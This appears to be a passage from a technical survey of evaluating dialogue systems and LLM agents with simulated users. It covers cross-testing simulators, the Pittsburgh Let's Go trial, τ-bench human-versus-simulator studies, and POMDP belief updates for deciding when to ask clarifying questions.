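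They built three simulated users (bigram, Levin and Pietquin) from the same 697 Communicator calls. The task was to book a one-way flight, which required four details: origin, destination, date and time. Each detail could be unknown, known or confirmed, so a conversation could be in 3⁴ = 81 states. They trained one strategy with each user for 100,000 rounds. To score a conversation, they gave 25 points for each detail the system obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, then subtracted one point for every system action.

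The bigram strategy scored 129.9 with the bigram user it had trained on. This looked like a 20% improvement over the best hand-written Communicator system, which had scored 108.2 with real callers. The same strategy scored 62.9 with the Pietquin user.

The cause was the way the strategy had learned to confirm details. Communicator systems often confirmed one detail while asking for another, as in "And what date do you want to go to New York?" Callers answered the question, so the bigram user learned to reply after such confirmations. The strategy then learned to mention a detail without asking a question, because the bigram user replied anyway. The Pietquin user, like most people, usually didn't reply if the detail was right, so the system spent many turns waiting for a confirmation.

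Strategies trained with the two better simulated users did no worse than the strategy trained with the bigram user when tested with the bigram user. A test with a poor simulated user can therefore make a bad strategy look as good as a good one.

Cross-testing can still miss flaws that all the simulated users share. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four details at once. On average, the learned strategies asked for more than 90% of the missing details at each point, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably have answered only part of such a question, and the recogniser would have misheard more of the reply. None of the three simulated users reproduced these difficulties, so cross-testing could not reveal the problem.

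Schatzmann and colleagues therefore tried a check that uses no simulated user. For each learned strategy, they measured how closely the system's actions in each of 643 recorded calls resembled it, and whether the closer calls had scored better. The correlation between resemblance and score was strongest for the Pietquin strategy (0.28), followed by the Levin strategy (0.21). The bigram strategy's correlation of 0.16 was not statistically significant. This ranking is sensible, but the check is of little use for judging a strategy that behaves unlike anything in the recordings.

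An LLM agent trained and tested with the same simulated user could go wrong in the same way. For instance, it might learn that this user agrees to anything it proposes.

### Grading the user directly and indirectly

Researchers could grade a simulated user directly, by comparing it with recorded people, or indirectly, by finding out whether it was useful.

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young graded simulated users directly in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They gave each simulated user the start of a real call and compared its next turn with the caller's. They measured the match by precision, the share of the simulated user's acts that the caller also performed, and recall, the share of the caller's acts that the simulated user also produced.

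| Simulated user | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 18% | 22% |
| Levin | 38% | 32% |
| Pietquin | 40% | 33% |

The order is plausible, but the percentages are hard to interpret because, as with BLEU, a reasonable reply gets no credit if the recorded person said something else.

They also generated 150 conversations with each user and compared these as a group with the real calls. The Pietquin user's conversations had nearly the right average length, but their lengths varied too little. Simulated callers reached their goals more often than real ones and took longer to do so, perhaps because real callers lose patience and hang up. The simulated callers also made too few requests that the system couldn't understand, such as asking for a window seat.

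None of these statistics can prove that a simulated user is realistic. As Schatzmann and colleagues point out, a program that always hung up after the average number of turns would get a perfect score for average length.

The indirect approach is to test whether a strategy developed with the simulated user works elsewhere, either by cross-testing or, better, in a trial with people. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, did both for an in-car music player. They used 21 Wizard-of-Oz sessions to build two simulated users, one with more varied behaviour for training and one that matched the recordings more closely for testing. They justified the split partly by citing Ai, Tetreault and Litman, who had found that a random simulated user can train a better strategy than an accurate one that covers too few kinds of behaviour.

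Seventeen people then tried the trained strategy and a baseline that imitated the average human wizard. The trained strategy scored higher, as it had in simulation, but by a smaller margin. Its mean reward was 44 in simulation and 38 with people, while the baseline's was −1,741 in simulation and −628 with people.

One reason was that the baseline's conversations took 8.4 turns in simulation but only 5.9 with people. Real users tended to start with the most informative detail, such as the exact song, while simulated users mostly waited for the system to ask about each detail.

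### Seven users, one agent

With LLM agents, researchers can keep the agent fixed and change the simulated user to see how much the score depends on the user. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven different models as the user, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. It used 375 tasks from the telecom, airline, shop and banking domains of the τ-bench family, with one run per task.

They also graded the simulated user. A language model wrote four to eight criteria for each task, based on the user's private instruction and the general rules for simulated users, and a second model reviewed the criteria. A run counts as faithful only if the user meets every criterion that applies.

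| Model playing the user | Agent's mean reward | Share of faithful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .720 | .752 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .644 | .599 |

The same agent's score varies by 15 points depending on which of the seven users plays the customer. Some of this gap is chance, since each task was run only once. But a rough calculation suggests that if all seven users were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about six points or less.

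In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions. In one telecom run that still passed, the user said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never called the tool to do so.

The most common breach, with 480 cases, was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. For example, one user opened a telecom call by giving a full name and phone number. When users volunteered information early, the agent's pass rate was only about four points lower on average, and in more than half of the comparisons it was higher. When the user strayed from its goal, which happened 134 times, the pass rate fell by more than 50 points.

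Early disclosure hardly affects the reward, presumably because a capable agent would have asked for the phone number anyway and the database ends up the same. But it does reduce the agent's work. In successful runs with a talkative user, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

Volunteered information matters most when the agent would not have asked for it. Suppose Mia Li's ticket is 30 hours old, so the agent may cancel it only if her insurance covers the reason. The scenario tests whether the agent finds out why she wants to cancel. If the simulated Mia Li begins by explaining that she is ill and insured, an agent that never checks reasons will pass, and so will one that always checks. The reward is correct for that run, but the run no longer tests what the scenario's author intended.

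An evaluator who looks for simulated-user errors only in failed runs will miss the errors in successful ones. This also biases the score upwards, because some failures are excused while every success is kept. It would be fairer to check all the runs and repeat any scenario in which the user broke an important instruction, whether or not the agent passed.

The fidelity scores are uncertain because the model that wrote the criteria also graded the runs, and only one person audited a sample. Jain and Sandhu ran a separate check on the telecom tasks by comparing the user's tool calls with the ones the scenario required. In 23 of the 54 runs with a missing action, the user had passed every criterion, so the grader missed some breaches.

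### Crossing users with systems

*clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) paired six language models, acting as users, with several booking systems on tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about visiting Cambridge. The two systems below both run on Qwen2.5-32B. One uses a single model for everything, while the other uses a model to decide which of several specialised modules to run next.

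| Model playing the user | Bookings completed, single model | Bookings completed, modules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% |

The single-model system ranged from nearly useless to perfect, depending on the simulated user. The choice of user also changed which system looked better, with the modular system ahead for two of the six users and behind for the rest. Some of these reversals may be chance, since there were so few tasks, but a developer who had tried only Llama-3.2-3B as the user would have picked the modular system with some confidence.

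Chalamalasetti and colleagues recommend testing a system with several simulated users and reporting the difference between its best and worst results. A small difference is meant to show that the system copes with all kinds of people. The measure is a useful warning sign, but a very small model playing the user may lose track of its goal, in which case no system could complete the booking. A small difference can also mean that a system is consistently poor. One modular version with a fixed sequence of steps, built on Llama-3.3-70B, had a much smaller difference than the systems in the table, but only because it never completed more than 53% of the bookings.

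The choice of simulated user doesn't always matter this much. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where an agent can ask a simulated user for help with a task, the agent's score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across the models that simulated the user. A manual review found 4 of 312 replies to be wrong. Perhaps a simulated user that mainly answers the agent's questions has fewer chances to change the test than one that leads the conversation.

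### Obeying the script or resembling a person

Jain and Sandhu measure whether a simulated user follows its instructions, which they stress is not the same as being realistic. A real customer may well open with a name and phone number, much as Rieser and Lemon's participants started with the most informative detail. A simulated user that waits for each question gets a perfect fidelity score, but the waiting may make it less realistic.

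UserLM-8b has the opposite problem of adding demands as the conversation goes on. People do this too, but it can make scores wrong in a test with an answer key. If a simulated Mia Li decided on the spot that she also wanted a second suitcase, an agent that added it correctly would fail because the resulting database wouldn't match the key.

How human a simulated user seems also doesn't predict the score a system will get. Chalamalasetti and colleagues had an annotator compare simulated conversations with human ones on the same tasks and pick the more natural of each pair. The annotator picked the simulated conversation in 19 of 50 pairs when Qwen2.5-32B played the user, and in 8 of 50 when Llama-3.3-70B did. Yet both systems in the table completed more bookings with the Llama user.

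Whether a simulated user should stick to its script or resemble real customers depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator is comparing two agents against an answer key, the simulated user should stick to the script, because otherwise the agents face different tasks. If the evaluator wants to estimate how an agent will do with customers, the simulated user should resemble those customers, and the scoring has to handle unplanned requests. An evaluator who wants both answers probably needs two simulated users and two sets of results.

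A simulated user may produce the same success rate as real people even though the agent fails for different reasons. For example, an agent might fail four of ten scenarios with real people because it misreads the rules, and a different four with a simulated user because the simulated user forgets its order number. Both success rates are 60%, but a developer who studied the simulated failures would fix the wrong problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares which runs fail, whether the user or the agent was at fault, and what kind of mistake the agent made. It found that the best simulation method depended on how fidelity was measured.

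### Which older checks still work

Cross-testing can be used on agentic assistants almost unchanged. A developer can train or tune an agent with one simulated user and test it with another that played no part in development. The two should differ in more than the underlying model. All three of the 2005 simulated users would answer four questions at once, and LLM users from three companies may similarly all be too patient, because their developers trained them to be helpful.

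Comparing simulated conversations with real ones as groups also still works, and it takes few resources. An evaluator with a few hundred real transcripts can check whether simulated customers write messages of similar length, ask as many questions and give up as often as real customers do. Matching individual turns is less useful now, since an LLM agent can lead the conversation into situations the recorded person never faced.

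The old warning about average length also applies to LLM users. Zhou and colleagues tested their evaluation measures by planting ten known faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or being lenient with one particular agent. Ending conversations too early improved some of the measures of realism, because the simulated users had been talking for longer than real people.

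Four earlier sets of measures detected none, five, six and six of the ten faults. None of the four detected the simulated user that favoured one agent, which is a concern for ranking agents. Zhou and colleagues' own set detected all ten, but they designed it with these gaps in mind, and a fault counted as detected if any single measure fell reliably. They used the set to grade six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The simulated user that produced the most accurate ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

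The agenda could also be worth reviving. A program could keep the goal and the stack and decide what the user reveals at each turn, while a language model reads the agent's messages and puts the chosen acts into words. The simulated user would then have far fewer chances to volunteer its phone number or invent a demand. Designers would still have to decide what happens when an agent asks about something the goal doesn't cover, and the language model could still misread the question.

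## Do results with stand-in users hold for real users?

Evaluators rarely test a system on the people it is meant for. Instead, they recruit testers and give them scenarios, or they use a simulated user. Both are stand-ins because neither actually needs to catch a bus or change a flight.

A result from stand-in users can hold for real users in some respects and fail in others. A company deciding whether an agent is ready needs the success rate to be the same with real users. A company choosing between two agents only needs the one that does better in the test to also do better in use. A developer trying to fix an agent needs it to fail in the same ways with stand-in and real users.

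### The Pittsburgh bus test

Let's Go, an automated bus timetable built at Carnegie Mellon University, answered calls to the Port Authority's phone line in Pittsburgh after the call centre closed for the night. It had handled more than 130,000 calls since 2005. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues describe using the line to compare systems from four teams. Callers had to give a departure stop, an arrival stop and a time to get an answer.

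The first round was a controlled test. The callers were mainly dialogue researchers from around the world, and most didn't know Pittsburgh. A web page showed them eight scenarios, mostly in pictures to avoid suggesting any wording. In one, the caller had to get from the corner of Forbes and Morewood to the airport on the 28X by 10:45 a.m. Each person phoned every system twice. One system, a student's class project, had connection problems and poor results, so the organisers dropped it. The other three took calls from the public in July and August 2010, for 14 days each.

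Black and colleagues labelled the calls by hand. A call succeeded if the system correctly did one of the following:

- gave the timetable for the requested stops, on the requested route if the caller had named one
- told the caller that no bus was available for that route
- told the caller that no bus ran at that time

They also accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk, a time within an hour of the one requested, and a different route that served the same trip. A call that ended without an answer counted as a failure, even though some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived.

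| System | Success, controlled test | Success, real callers | Word error rate, controlled test | Word error rate, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 beat system 4 by about 15 points in the controlled test but lost to it by 7 points in actual use. Each gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The small drops for systems 1 and 4 could be due to chance.

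To find out why, Black and colleagues fitted a curve for each system relating the probability of success to the word error rate. All three curves fell similarly. In the controlled test, systems 3 and 4 had about the same word error rate, and system 3 succeeded more often. With real callers, system 3's error rate rose by almost 15 points and system 4's by only 8, which seems to account for much of the difference in success.

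Black and colleagues suspect that the systems' prompts affected how well they recognized callers' speech. System 4 always asked for one item at a time, which limits what a caller is likely to say. System 3 guided callers less and confirmed less often, which made its calls the quickest. The public may need the guidance, while researchers may speak in a way that a system can handle without it.

Patience may also have affected the results. On all three systems, real callers made shorter calls and used fewer words per turn than stand-in users. They may have been less patient to begin with, or may have given up because the system kept mishearing them.

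### The same success rate with different failures

System 4's success rate barely changed, so the researchers might look like good stand-ins for its real callers. But its failures changed a great deal. These percentages of calls follow from the breakdown that Black and colleagues give:

| How the call ended | System 3, controlled | System 3, real | System 4, controlled | System 4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
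| Correct timetable | 75% | 53% | 65% | 65% |
| Correct "no bus" | 15% | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| Wrong timetable | 9% | 3% | 16% | 6% |
| Wrong "no bus" | 0% | 18% | 0% | 11% |
| No answer | 1% | 14% | 10% | 11% |

In system 4's controlled calls, every "no bus" answer was right, so a developer who studied those calls would have tried to fix the wrong timetables and left the "no bus" answers alone. With real callers, more than half of the "no bus" answers were wrong on each of the three systems. Black and colleagues don't explain these errors. Perhaps the systems misrecognized a stop or a route and searched for a trip that no bus makes.

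This kind of failure is hard for the caller to detect. A caller who gets the timetable for the wrong stop may notice the stop's name, but one who is wrongly told that there is no bus may pay for a taxi without questioning it. Customers have the same difficulty detecting the error when an LLM agent wrongly tells them that the rules forbid a refund.

A correct "no" can still be a poor answer. Black and colleagues give the example of a caller who asks for a bus to the airport from where they are standing, when a direct bus leaves from two blocks away. They ask whether success should be a matter of degree but leave the question open.

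### Students and the public

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, had already compared recruited and real callers on a single version of Let's Go. Their review of 15 earlier experiments found that researchers typically brought students or colleagues into a quiet laboratory, so the team did the same with 39 students. They compared the students' 102 usable calls with 200 calls from the public.

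The students completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%. A program counted a call as complete if the system had collected enough details to search and had then reported a result. It didn't check whether the result was right, so both figures may be too high. One of the three student scenarios required a change of bus, which the system wasn't built to handle, so the gap might have been wider with easier scenarios.

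The students talked more and took more turns, while the public interrupted more, asked for help more and pressed more keys. About 20% of the public's utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the students'. However, the overall mix of dialogue acts was similar, and Ai and colleagues thought that student calls might be good enough for building simulated users that exchange only dialogue acts.

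The opening requests differed too. Students often began with a place, as their scenarios encouraged. Most of the public began with a route number, because many already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. So the scenarios mostly tested finding the right bus, which many real callers didn't need help with. Better acting by the students wouldn't have fixed this, nor would a better simulated user with the same scenarios.

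### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. The first, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), kept GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four shop tasks by typing to the agent.

To select tasks by difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulated user was 50% by design. With the US participants it was 45.2%.

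A gap of under five points looks harmless, but an average can hide errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the human runs at that level. If the simulated rate were 20 points too high on half the runs and 20 points too low on the other half, the averages would match but the calibration error would be 20. The calibration error for US participants was 15.1. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of runs with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of runs with people.

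Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true simulated success rate of 30% will fail all five runs about one time in six. It would then count as a 0% task, and new runs with either real or simulated users would probably have a higher success rate. This doesn't explain the shortfall at the 60% level, although three tasks are weak evidence. Running the simulated user again on the same 18 tasks would have helped to separate this selection effect from any difference between simulated and real users.

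The results also depended on who the participants were:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated user's 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second. The difference between the two US groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant. The study shows that testing with a single simulated customer can hide a large difference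 in how well an agent serves people, but it can't show that the agent misunderstood the dialect itself, because the US groups also differed in race.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed runs of each kind and decided who was at fault:

| At fault | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 49% | 24% |
| The user | 40% | 62% |
| Both | 2% | 11% |
| Something else | 9% | 2% |

Some participants misunderstood, expressed themselves ambiguously or did only part of what the instructions asked. A good agent should cope with some of this, for example by asking which of two orders the customer means. But some of these failures happen only because the participants had instructions to follow. If a participant forgets the second of two returns, the run is marked as a failure because the result doesn't match the answer key. A real customer who wants two returns is less likely to forget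 one, and if they do, the agent isn't graded against a key.

In a separate experiment without people, they changed the model that played the customer on all 115 shop tasks. The same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nearly 9 points. Jain and Sandhu also found that scores varied with the simulated user, with a spread of 15 points across the seven they tested.

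### All the tasks, with 451 people

The second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the US to play the customer across all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. It also ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher score than that, up to 77.8%. The Sim2Real team describe four ways in which the simulated customers behaved differently from people:

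- **Style.** Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, against 29% of people's. It used a polite phrase in 49% of turns, and people did so in 15%.
- **Information.** Simulated users gave more details at a time. UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like a user, packed in 4.8 names, numbers or codes per turn, against 2.6 for people.
- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, twice as often as people. UserLM-8b did so in only 3.0%, and sounded certain ten times as often as people did.
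- **Reaction to errors.** Simulated users tended to change their approach politely where people complained. GPT-4o switched to another request or method in 19.1% of turns, against 8.4% for people.

The last measure is rough, because the researchers counted words such as "instead" in every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Their examples are clearer. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent finds a different booking. The human participant kept saying that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip anyway.

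The Sim2Real team conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but the study doesn't show which of the simulated users' behaviours raises the scores. Giving details early may matter less than expected, since it made little difference to the pass rate in Jain and Sandhu's tests. Human mistakes with the instructions could account for some of the gap, as they did for many failures in Seshadri and colleagues' study. However, the Sim2Real team used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played the part badly, which should have removed the most careless ones.

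The tasks may also favour simulated users. Yao and colleagues checked the instructions with a language model playing the customer, so they could easily have missed wording that a model understood but a person would misread.

Four of the 31 simulated users were models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, and the agent scored below 63.6% with each of them. The Sim2Real team attributed this to poor instruction-following, so a lower agent score does not prove that a simulated user is more realistic.

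The Sim2Real paper also reports a calibration error, calculated using five levels of difficulty. The error was 8.1 points between one batch of human participants and another. GPT-4o had one of the lower scores for human-like style, but its error was only 9.6 points, the smallest among the general-purpose models in the main comparison. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style but had an error of 17.2 points. The best simulated users may therefore be nearly as good as a new group of human testers for estimating success rates, even if their messages don't read like a real customer's.

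### Ratings and rewards

In the Sim2Real study, each participant filled in a survey after the conversation, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than people did. Its average was 1.11 points higher on whether the agent felt human, which is over half the length of that question's three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use the agent again, which was rated out of five. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

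The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that scored zero, or about 127 of 180. They considered 33% of the runs with full marks failures or only partial successes.

This is a striking mismatch, but it doesn't show that the keys were wrong 127 times. There are at least three possible explanations for a zero that the customer calls a success:

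1. The agent made a mistake in the records, which the participant couldn't see.
2. The key was wrong, or the instructions left something open that the key did not. Cuadron and colleagues found many such faults in these tasks.
3. The participant misread the instructions and got what they thought they were supposed to want.

The study doesn't sort the runs into these groups, but rescoring them against corrected keys would show roughly how large the second group is. In the opposite mismatch, some runs may have earned full marks because the agent correctly refused a request. Survey participants could answer "No – due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the runs they described this way had full marks.

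### Why the two studies differ

| | Seshadri and colleagues | The Sim2Real team |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 from the shop, spread evenly by difficulty | 115 from the shop and 50 from the airline |
| Success with people in the US | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% with one | Up to 77.8% with 31 |

These results should not be read as a gap of 5 points in one study and 14 in the other. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and the highest of many results usually looks extreme. Seshadri and colleagues compared people with a single simulated user, whose average they had fixed at 50% through their choice of tasks.

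Seshadri and colleagues also changed the instructions for participants, removing names and hints about personality and telling them to open with a given email address. That left people less room to be vague at the start, which might have narrowed the gap. About half of the US participants spoke African American Vernacular English, which widened the gap. With only the speakers of Standard American English, the overall gap would have disappeared.

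Both studies found that simulated customers are about two to three times as polite as people, and that tests with them can give wrong results even in a simple shop. In both studies, participants were acting and had nothing to lose if the agent cancelled the wrong order. Both also used original τ-bench tasks, which have known errors. The Sim2Real study had three people per task, which is enough for an average over 165 tasks but gives little information about any one task.

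### Asking the simulated user to behave differently

One way to make simulated users more realistic is to describe real customers in their prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated user to be polite only once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the 45.2% it achieved with real users in the US. Calibration improved for some groups but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians.

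The researchers also gave the simulated user a name and a city. When it had an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, its success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% that real Indian participants achieved, but the calibration error fell by 7.9 points. Part of these shifts may be chance, because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each change.

*Sim2Real* tested GPT-5 mini with a longer prompt, based on the paper's own findings, that instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. *AutoSim* (2026) found a similar problem with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several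 prompts changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones.

Other methods look more promising. *CUEing User Simulators* reuses 483 of the Sim2Real team's human runs to test simulated users based on recorded conversations. These simulated users matched the success rates and agent failures seen with real users better than other methods that give the model a personality. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users on coding and writing, and found that combining two with different habits came closer to the range of real behaviour than using either alone.

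The problem also varies with the kind of work. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people tried to pick the real user from pairs of coding sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The difference is easier to see in open-ended planning. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) collected over 2,000 conversations from 146 people planning trips, meals, presents or lessons. People mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing presents. An agent that writes good full itineraries in one go would therefore look better in simulation than it might with a customer who is still deciding.

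### Does the best agent stay the best?

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents the way real users do, because each tested only one agent with people. In a study separate from Sim2Real, Zhou and colleagues used simulated users to rank nine agents that make things such as web apps and documents. They compared each simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent.

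They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. If there were no ties, the best simulated user's score of 0.67 means 30 pairs were in the same order and 6 were reversed, while another's score of 0.44 means 26 were in the same order and 10 were reversed. So a simulated user could probably separate a very good agent from a poor one, but it's unreliable for choosing between two close competitors. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it had towards one agent could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

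Two simulated users can agree on a ranking that differs from real users' ranking. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models help people manage their emotions, used two simulated users, and each favoured its own model. With those models removed, the two simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with a human ranking were only 0.82 and 0.70. The models that people ranked first and second were in the middle of the simulated rankings.

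### Broad simulation and a smaller human check

The Sim2Real paper recommends that developers run every scenario with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. It also recommends reporting whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

The human runs can also be used to correct the simulated score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 500 scenarios with a simulated user. On 100 of those scenarios, it succeeds in 77% with the simulated user but only 65% with people. Simulation overestimated the success rate on those 100 by 12 points, so the estimate for all 500 with real users is 78 − 12, or 66%. Chen and colleagues' PULSE method corrects satisfaction ratings in much the same way. Evaluators have to measure the correction separately for each agent, because an agent trained with simulated users may have learned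 habits that only work on them.

A small check is better at finding a large error in the success rate than at confirming a ranking. If two agents succeed about two-thirds of the time and each has 100 runs with people, the standard error of the difference is between six and seven points, so they would need to differ by about 13 points for a clear result. Using the same scenarios for both agents helps, but the live test in Pittsburgh had 1,100 calls to systems 3 and 4 when it found a difference of 7 points. The choice of participants also matters, because a check that used only young speakers of Standard American English would have missed the biggest difference Seshadri and colleagues found.

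Recruited people are stand-ins too, and in Pittsburgh they made every system look at least slightly better than it was. We can't assume the same will happen with typed conversations, which have no speech recognition errors. Real customers are less patient than paid participants, but they know what they want and have no instructions to misread, so their success rate could be higher or lower.

A company can test whether results hold for real users by giving the agent a small share of its customers once the agent has done well with recruited users. Real customers' requests have no answer key, so someone has to read the conversations and check the records, as Black and colleagues did with the bus calls. Refusals would be a good place to start, because in the controlled test systems 3 and 4 never wrongly told a caller that there was no bus, but with the public they did so in 18% and 11% of calls.

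## Uncertainty about what the user wants: belief tracking and clarifying questions

Systems 3 and 4 in the Pittsburgh bus trial kept a probability for each thing the caller might want and updated it after every turn. According to Young and colleagues, both used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of how to act when you can't see the true situation. The model gives a precise rule for when to ask a question before acting, a decision LLM agents also face.

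### Combining several bad guesses

Simpler systems could use the speech recogniser's confidence score to decide what to confirm. Schatzmann and colleagues describe one such rule. If the score is high, the system mentions the recognised city in passing and moves on. If it's low, the system asks the caller to confirm the city with a yes or no, and if it's very low, it asks for the city again.

The rule looks at one utterance at a time, which wastes evidence. Suppose a caller says "Trento" twice and the recogniser gives these invented scores:

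| | Torino | Trento | Milano | Roma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | .50 | .40 | .05 | .05 |
| Second attempt | .05 | .40 | .50 | .05 |
| Belief after both | .12 | .75 | .12 | .01 |

A system that keeps only the top-scoring guess gets Torino the first time and Milano the second. But if we multiply each city's two scores and rescale the results to add up to 1, Trento gets .75, though it was never the top guess. This assumes that the four cities were equally likely at the start and that the recogniser's two mistakes were unrelated. Young and colleagues count combining evidence across turns as a main advantage of the approach, since a caller who keeps repeating something will eventually be understood.

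### The belief update

A POMDP for dialogue has these parts:

- a hidden state s, which includes the user's goal
- an action a, such as asking a question or making a booking
- an observation o, which is what the recogniser and parser report, rightly or wrongly
- a belief b(s), the probability that the system gives to each state
- a reward for each action, depending on the state

After each turn, the system calculates a new belief b′ for every possible state s′:

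b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over all the old states s adjusts the old belief for the chance that the user's goal has changed. The first factor is the probability of hearing o if s′ is the true state. The sign ∝ means the system then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a system believes that a caller is leaving from Torino (.6) or Trento (.4). It asks which, and the recogniser gets the answer right 90% of the time. Callers rarely change their departure city halfway through, so we can leave the old belief as it is. If the system hears "Trento":

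1. Torino gets .1 × .6 = .06.
2. Trento gets .9 × .4 = .36.
3. The total is .42, so the new beliefs are .06/.42 ≈ .14 for Torino and .36/.42 ≈ .86 for Trento.

If it hears "Torino" instead, the belief in Torino rises to .54/.58, or about .93.

### Book now or ask first?

To choose an action, the system also needs a value for each outcome. For example, a correct booking might score 10 points, a wrong one −20, and each question −1.

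- Booking from Torino now is worth .6 × 10 − .4 × 20 = −2.
- Asking once and booking whichever city it hears is worth .9 × 10 − .1 × 20 − 1 = 6.

So the system should ask, even if the penalty for asking were 8, because knowing the answer improves the expected result of the booking by 9.

The system can do better by planning further ahead. If it keeps asking until it has heard one city two more times than the other, it needs 2.4 questions on average and books the right city 98.8% of the time, which is worth about 7.2. This again assumes that mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because a recogniser that mishears someone's accent once will probably mishear it again.

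The size of the penalty changes which of these three rules is best:

| Reward for a wrong booking | Book at once | Ask once | Ask until one city is two answers ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| −20 | −2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| −100 | −34 | −2 | 6.2 |

One question is enough when the penalty for a mistake is small, but not when it is very large. The penalty also affects how sure the system must be before it skips the question. If it can ask at most once, it should ask whenever its belief in the more likely city is below .82 with the −2 penalty, or below .87 with the −20 penalty.

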